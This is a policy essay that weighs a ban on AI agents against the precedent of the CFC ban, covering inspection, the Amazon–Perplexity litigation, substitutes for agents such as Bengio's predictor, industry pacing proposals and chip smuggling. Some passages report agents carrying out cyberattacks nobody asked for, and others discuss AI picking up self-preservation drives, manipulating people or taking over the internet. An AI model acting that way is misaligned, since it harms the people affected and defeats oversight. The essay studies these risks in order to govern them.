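Inspectors enforcing a ban on agents would learn more from the company that runs the model. Its records should show whether a customer sent a single document for translation or several hundred requests in a row, each containing the result of the one before. A long chain is not proof, since people also have long conversations with AI services, but replies sent within a second all night are unlikely to come from a person. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained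 model, inside a secure and closely monitored data centre. They think monitoring every running copy would be difficult, because inspectors would first have to know about every copy. Customers might also object to inspectors reading their requests. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and recommend methods that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data.

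Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own chips without going through the company, keeping their own records or none. Copying the weights uses up no raw material, so inspectors would have no equivalent of carbon tetrachloride to count. A ban could stop new releases, but it could not recall the copies people already have. CFCs in old refrigerators could not be recalled either, but they leaked away and the machines wore out, whereas a stored model does not decay.

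Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power required for a given capability, so an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics chips. If those became powerful enough to run banned agents, a count of specialised AI chips would miss them.

### What websites can see

An agent that shops or books flights leaves traces outside the data centre. A website can record each visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself and the timing of clicks. But most websites also have human visitors, who leave the same kinds of traces. Each site records only its own visitors, so there is no worldwide total of agents. Nobody declares how many agents they send out, so there would be nothing to compare a total with.

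A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how unsettled the rules are even for agents that people use openly. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. One of Amazon's objections was that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts.

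*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the customer's own computer and behaves like any other browser. When the customer asks for a product, Comet's Assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups told the court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon therefore receives requests from a customer's browser. Perplexity can see more of the activity, since it receives a series of pictures from one shopping trip and knows what the user asked for.

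On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. Federal hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason, although Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service. Later that month Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, describing the Assistant as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the district court.

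The judges interpreted laws against hacking, not a law about agents. A legislature that banned some agents could require the rest to identify themselves. Websites could then separate declared agents from other visitors, but undeclared agents would still be mixed in with people. The dispute also doesn't test whether a website can detect an agent that somebody wants to keep secret, because Perplexity advertised the Assistant and Amazon knew what to look for. Amazon's decision to go to court suggests it could not easily keep the agent out by technical means alone, though it may also have wanted a precedent.

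### Many partial checks instead of one signal

Baker and colleagues do not think verification needs a single decisive signal. They call their six checks largely independent, so a violator would have to escape all of them. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing an operation, it would escape all three only one time in eight:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The CFC-11 investigation supports this reply, because the air measurements never led to a factory and campaigners found the foam makers by asking them. Anyone who sold banned agents would also need customers, and an investigator could pose as one. That approach would not find someone who ran agents only for their own purposes, because they would have nothing to advertise.

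Insiders are most useful against large operations. If each person who knows about an operation has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people who know. With 200 people the chance is 98 per cent, but with ten it is only 18 per cent. In reality the decisions are not independent, since colleagues share loyalties and fears. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An informant also needs a trustworthy official to report to, which some Chinese foam makers' neighbours may have lacked.

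Koopmanschap and Barten's findings weaken the argument for layering checks when an operation is small, because most of the checks become less effective at the same time. A smaller site uses less power, has less visible cooling equipment, employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits and sales records. If satellites, electricity records and insiders had chances of 90, 70 and 80 per cent of exposing a large site, it would escape all three less than 1 per cent of the time. If the chances for a small site were 5, 5 and 10 per cent, it would escape the same three checks about 81 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how Baker and colleagues' conclusion could hold for thousands of chips but not for a few dozen.

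Layered checks also don't track the total amount of covert use. After China raided the CFC-11 plants, scientists could tell from measurements of the atmosphere that emissions had fallen, so they did not have to rely on the number of arrests. If police closed a hundred illegal agent businesses, nobody could measure how many were left.

Random inspections could fill part of that gap. Suppose 1 per cent of the data centres on an official list were running banned agents. Inspectors who visited 300 listed centres, chosen at random, would have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing every violator (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), provided they could recognise a violation. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1 per cent, though only among the centres on the list. Repeating the inspections each year would let them track changes in that share.

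## Would the other conditions of the CFC ban hold for AI agents?

Besides detection, the CFC ban relied on affordable substitutes, producers with other products to sell, trade restrictions and the gradual wearing out of old equipment. A ban on AI agents would need similar conditions, because inspectors can't catch everyone who has a strong reason to cheat.

### Services in place of agents

The idea that AI services could replace general agents predates the agents now on sale. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job requires every ability. Many specialised services could therefore meet the demand. The most important of these would develop new services. When a customer wanted something that did not yet exist, AI tools would help engineers design, build and test it.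 In principle, such a system could do anything a general agent could learn to do.

Drexler also thought services would be easier to control. Engineers can test each component separately, limit the information it holds and have independent systems check its work. A self-improving agent combines the developer and the product in one opaque system, which makes these precautions harder to take. He concluded that such agents "offer no compelling value".

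Critics objected that developing many separate systems would be expensive. Drexler replied that engineers already build complex systems by combining parts. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blogger who had discussed the model with him several times called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions.

Even if Drexler is right, his argument supports a much narrower ban than one on all agents. The agents he considers unnecessary modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He counts an agent with stable, bounded abilities as a service, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Software that plans and books a business trip could be a service in his sense, but it also acts like an agent, because it pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. A ban on agents would therefore be harder to define than the CFC ban, whose negotiators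 could identify the banned substances by chemical formula.

Drexler also did not expect services to replace general agents on their merits. He thought people would probably build such agents "unless actively prevented", partly because advanced services would make them easier to build. He was especially worried about agents told simply to make as much money as possible. The owner of such an agent wants to avoid deciding what job it should do next, but a bounded service leaves that decision to the owner.

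### An AI that predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a different substitute, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and AI developers could use it to build more capable systems more safely. It could also act as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

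*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might train the predictor. A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn human drives such as self-preservation. To avoid this, the design would turn most statements in the training text into records of who said what. If an author wrote that a drug works, the predictor would learn that the author made this claim and would have to estimate separately whether it is true. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so it would give the predictor no direct reason to manipulate anyone.

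The team proved an upper limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor anyway:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. To take invented figures, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, but the proof does not give their values. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The step that turns statements into records exists only as a list of requirements.

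A Scientist AI might not reduce the use of agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could build their predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI mainly as a supervisor for agents, for instance when one proposes to install a software patch. A supervisor is used alongside agents, so it is more like a leak detector for refrigerators than a replacement for CFC-12.

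Neither proposal comes with evidence that it can match agents on cost or performance. Drexler described a way of organising AI development, and Bengio's 2026 paper is theoretical. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building agents by early 2025. That suggests they expect customers to want agents, though the companies have had little reason to find out how well services could do the same work.

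The history of CFCs suggests this gap may not be permanent. HFC-134a was not ready in 1987 either, and research on substitutes multiplied only after the treaty created a market for them. DuPont alone spent more than $75 million on CFC substitutes in 1988 and 1989. LawZero, the organisation Bengio launched to develop his alternative, began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A ban on agents would give investors a reason to fund alternatives, as the treaty did for CFC substitutes.

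### If the substitute costs more

Governments might ban agents before services are good enough to replace them. Chinese foam makers faced a similar problem when HCFC-141b became scarce, and some returned to CFC-11 because it worked in the same machines. Returning to agents would be even easier, because a programmer can turn the model behind a service into an agent by adding ordinary software.

The temptation to use an illegal agent would depend on how much human involvement the law required. Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks a year, each of which takes an AI system 200 steps. An agent completes them alone, while a service has to stop at intervals for an employee, who costs $30 an hour, to spend 30 seconds checking the result and requesting the next step. The last column shows the fine that would cancel the saving from using an illegal agent if the chance of being caught were 5 per cent a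 year.

| Employee checks | Time per task | Extra cost a year | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100 minutes | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Every 10 steps | 10 minutes | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Every 50 steps | 2 minutes | $10,000 | $200,000 |

China's maximum fine for using CFC-11, about $150,000, would be too small in all three cases. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation to break the ban by letting a service take 50 steps between checks, but the service would then do much of what an agent does. Requiring a check after every step would make the rule clearer but give many more people a reason to break it.

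Some users might change how they work so that they no longer need agents, as electronics companies stopped needing CFCs to wash circuit boards when they stopped washing them. An airline could publish fares in a form that ordinary booking software can read, so its customers would no longer need an agent to click through the website. Such changes are harder to reverse than a switch from agents to services, but they suit routine transactions better than open-ended work such as research.

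### Companies that depend on the product

CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and estimated its potential market at $30 trillion.

A ban on agents would leave these companies with services to sell, but they would probably lose much of their revenue. If agents brought in half of a company's revenue and services won back 40 per cent of those sales, the company would lose 30 per cent of its revenue. These figures are hypothetical, but even a much smaller loss would exceed DuPont's. DuPont could also hope to earn wider margins on substitutes that few competitors knew how to make. AI companies already sell services, so a ban would not give them a new product.

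Even so, their leaders have asked for restrictions. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours.

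The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September and made further proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what Amodei and other leaders wanted. The table also includes Senator Bernie Sanders, who has pushed for a compulsory pause.

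| Proposed by | Main restriction | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next; government power to block training or release | Delays one use of new models |
| Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold | Limits ability, not autonomy |
| Hassabis | Global pact to keep humans in control of AI | Depends on what counts as control |
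| Sanders | Forced pause, with the most advanced AI made illegal | Bans the most capable systems, whether agents or services |

None of these is a ban on agents. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says pacing "does not mean halting model training". His position is closer to DuPont's in September 1986, when the company accepted a limit on growth, than to its position in March 1988, when it promised to stop making CFCs.

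AI companies may also have motives similar to DuPont's. DuPont feared strict American rules that would not apply to its European competitors. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the AI industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over China's, Chinese projects will overtake them. DuPont wanted a global rule for commercial reasons, but Amodei's argument is also about national security, on which a government is less likely to compromise.

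### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would hurt smaller rivals. He argued that audits and evaluations are fixed costs. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would have nothing left.

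The objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most advanced models, as Amodei's outline of "frontier AI legislation" implies. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. A ban on agents would have to cover these models too, and even small suppliers might have to prove that their services were not disguised agents. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is therefore stronger against a ban than against the proposal he was criticising.

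In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said a refusal would prove that they only wanted to capture the regulators. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The companies give something up by delaying, which counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, but they can easily reverse the delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic from the opposite side because it is still racing to build superintelligence, and considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

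A company's proposals deserve close reading when it hopes to profit from them, but that hope alone is not enough reason to reject them. DuPont expected to make money from CFC substitutes, and the phase-out it supported still protected the ozone layer.

Political conditions are less favourable than they were for CFCs. In the 1980s, American regulators wanted to move faster than DuPont. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington. A month later, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that politicians now saw AI leaders as a liability. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

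### Chips as a trade sanction

Withholding advanced chips looks like an even stronger sanction than the trade restrictions in Article 4. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a source that counts only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrower still because it depends on TSMC and ASML. A country outside the Protocol could build its own CFC plant far more easily than a country without chips could reproduce that supply chain.

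Existing chip controls are meant to slow down rivals. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues. Article 4 threatened countries with a loss of trade, but they could regain it by joining the treaty or meeting its limits. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls", so under his plan China could cooperate and still not receive the chips. He also supports three bills, including one called Chip Security, as part of his answer to the worry that China will overtake a slower American industry.

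Chip controls could become more like Article 4 if exporters sold to any country that accepted inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest something close to this, arguing that reliable checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some of the broad country-by-country bans and bring manufacturers more revenue. But the checks aren't ready. An exporter that sold chips first and inspected later could lose its leverage, because buyers could keep using the chips after relations broke down, whereas countries that depended on imported CFCs had to keep buying them.

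Trade in the agents' output would be harder to restrict. A country outside the agreement could use agents to write software or design a machine part, then export the result. Inspectors might find no sign in the product of how it was made. The Protocol's members faced this problem with circuit boards washed in CFC-113 and gave up trying to restrict them.

### Chip smuggling

Chip smugglers use some of the same tricks as CFC smugglers. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, much as CFC traders put CFC-12 in cylinders marked HCFC-22. At an illustrative $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. A data centre holding all of them would be about half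 the size of the smallest one that satellites can reliably detect.

The trade through Malaysia may have carried $3 billion worth of chips to China, or about 100,000 chips at the same price. That is 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. By one estimate, smuggled CFCs and similar chemicals made up more than 12 per cent of world production in the mid-1990s. The comparison may make chip controls look more effective than they are, because the chip figure covers only one smuggling route but is a share of several years of sales.

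Chips are also more rewarding to smuggle than CFCs were. On the American black market in 1997, a smuggler would have had to sell 50 to 77 30-pound cylinders of CFC-12 to bring in as much as one $30,000 chip. Chip smuggling also gives investigators fewer chances to find the seller, because a chip can run for years without another delivery, while a car owner with a leaking air conditioner had to buy more gas every few years.

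Customs officers are also in a weaker position to stop chip smuggling than CFC smuggling. CFC smugglers brought gas into countries that had banned it, where officials had good reason to look for it. Chip smugglers take chips out of countries that restrict exports and into one whose government wants them, so the receiving country's customs service is unlikely to help once a shipment has left. However, chips are easier to trace in one respect, because manufacturers can give each one a serial number, whereas molecules of CFC-12 are identical.

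Controls on chip smuggling would address only part of the problem, because an American company that wanted to run banned agents could buy its chips legally in the United States.

### The agents already in use

Exempting existing AI systems from a ban would be much riskier than the Montreal Protocol's exemption for old refrigerators. Chips fail or become obsolete, but better software can make the remaining ones more productive. If a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 went out of use each year and were not replaced, 43 per cent would be left after eight years. If better software doubled the work each chip could do every two years, the remaining chips could run almost seven times as many agents as the original stock.

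Stored models last indefinitely and need no refills, so ending production would not eventually cut off illegal users the way it did with CFCs. Governments would have to ban the use of agents as well as their production and sale, as Europe did with CFCs around 2000.

Old models would still become less effective as their knowledge went out of date, and websites could improve their defences against them. But if developers kept publishing better models for use in services, people could download those and turn them into better agents. To stop the stock from improving, governments would have to restrict the release of some models that were legal to use as services.

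### Doubts about the ozone model

Some scholars think people have drawn the wrong lessons from the ozone case even for climate policy. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) challenges the assumptions that science drives political decisions and that scientists must speak to governments with one voice. DuPont accepted a limit in 1986 while it still considered the science uncertain, which supports some of this scepticism. For AI, this means that agreement among researchers about the dangers of agents might not be enough to produce a ban, but governments might not have to wait for that agreement before acting.

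The Stimson Center is more hopeful about applying the Protocol's methods elsewhere. Its study of cyberspace recommends a mixture of binding commitments, regular reporting, rewards and penalties, with compliance judged by objective and realistic criteria. An agreement on AI could include most of these. The criteria are the weak point, because autonomy has no unit comparable to the tonnes in which governments can report CFC-12 production. Governments could count chips or the steps an AI system takes between human checks, but both are imperfect measures of what people fear.

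Barrett's doubts about the credibility of trade restrictions in a climate treaty also apply here. Agents could contribute to almost any product or service, so a country that tried to block everything made with their help would harm much of its own economy. A threat to restrict only trade in chips would be more credible.

Governments may also have less time to control AI agents. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and developing countries had another 23 to end CFC production. Governments could begin with a modest cut in CFCs because the damage built up slowly and a few more years of emissions would not be catastrophic, and the Protocol let them tighten its limits later without negotiating a new treaty each time. Amodei, however, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet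 within six to twelve months, though his forecast may be wrong.
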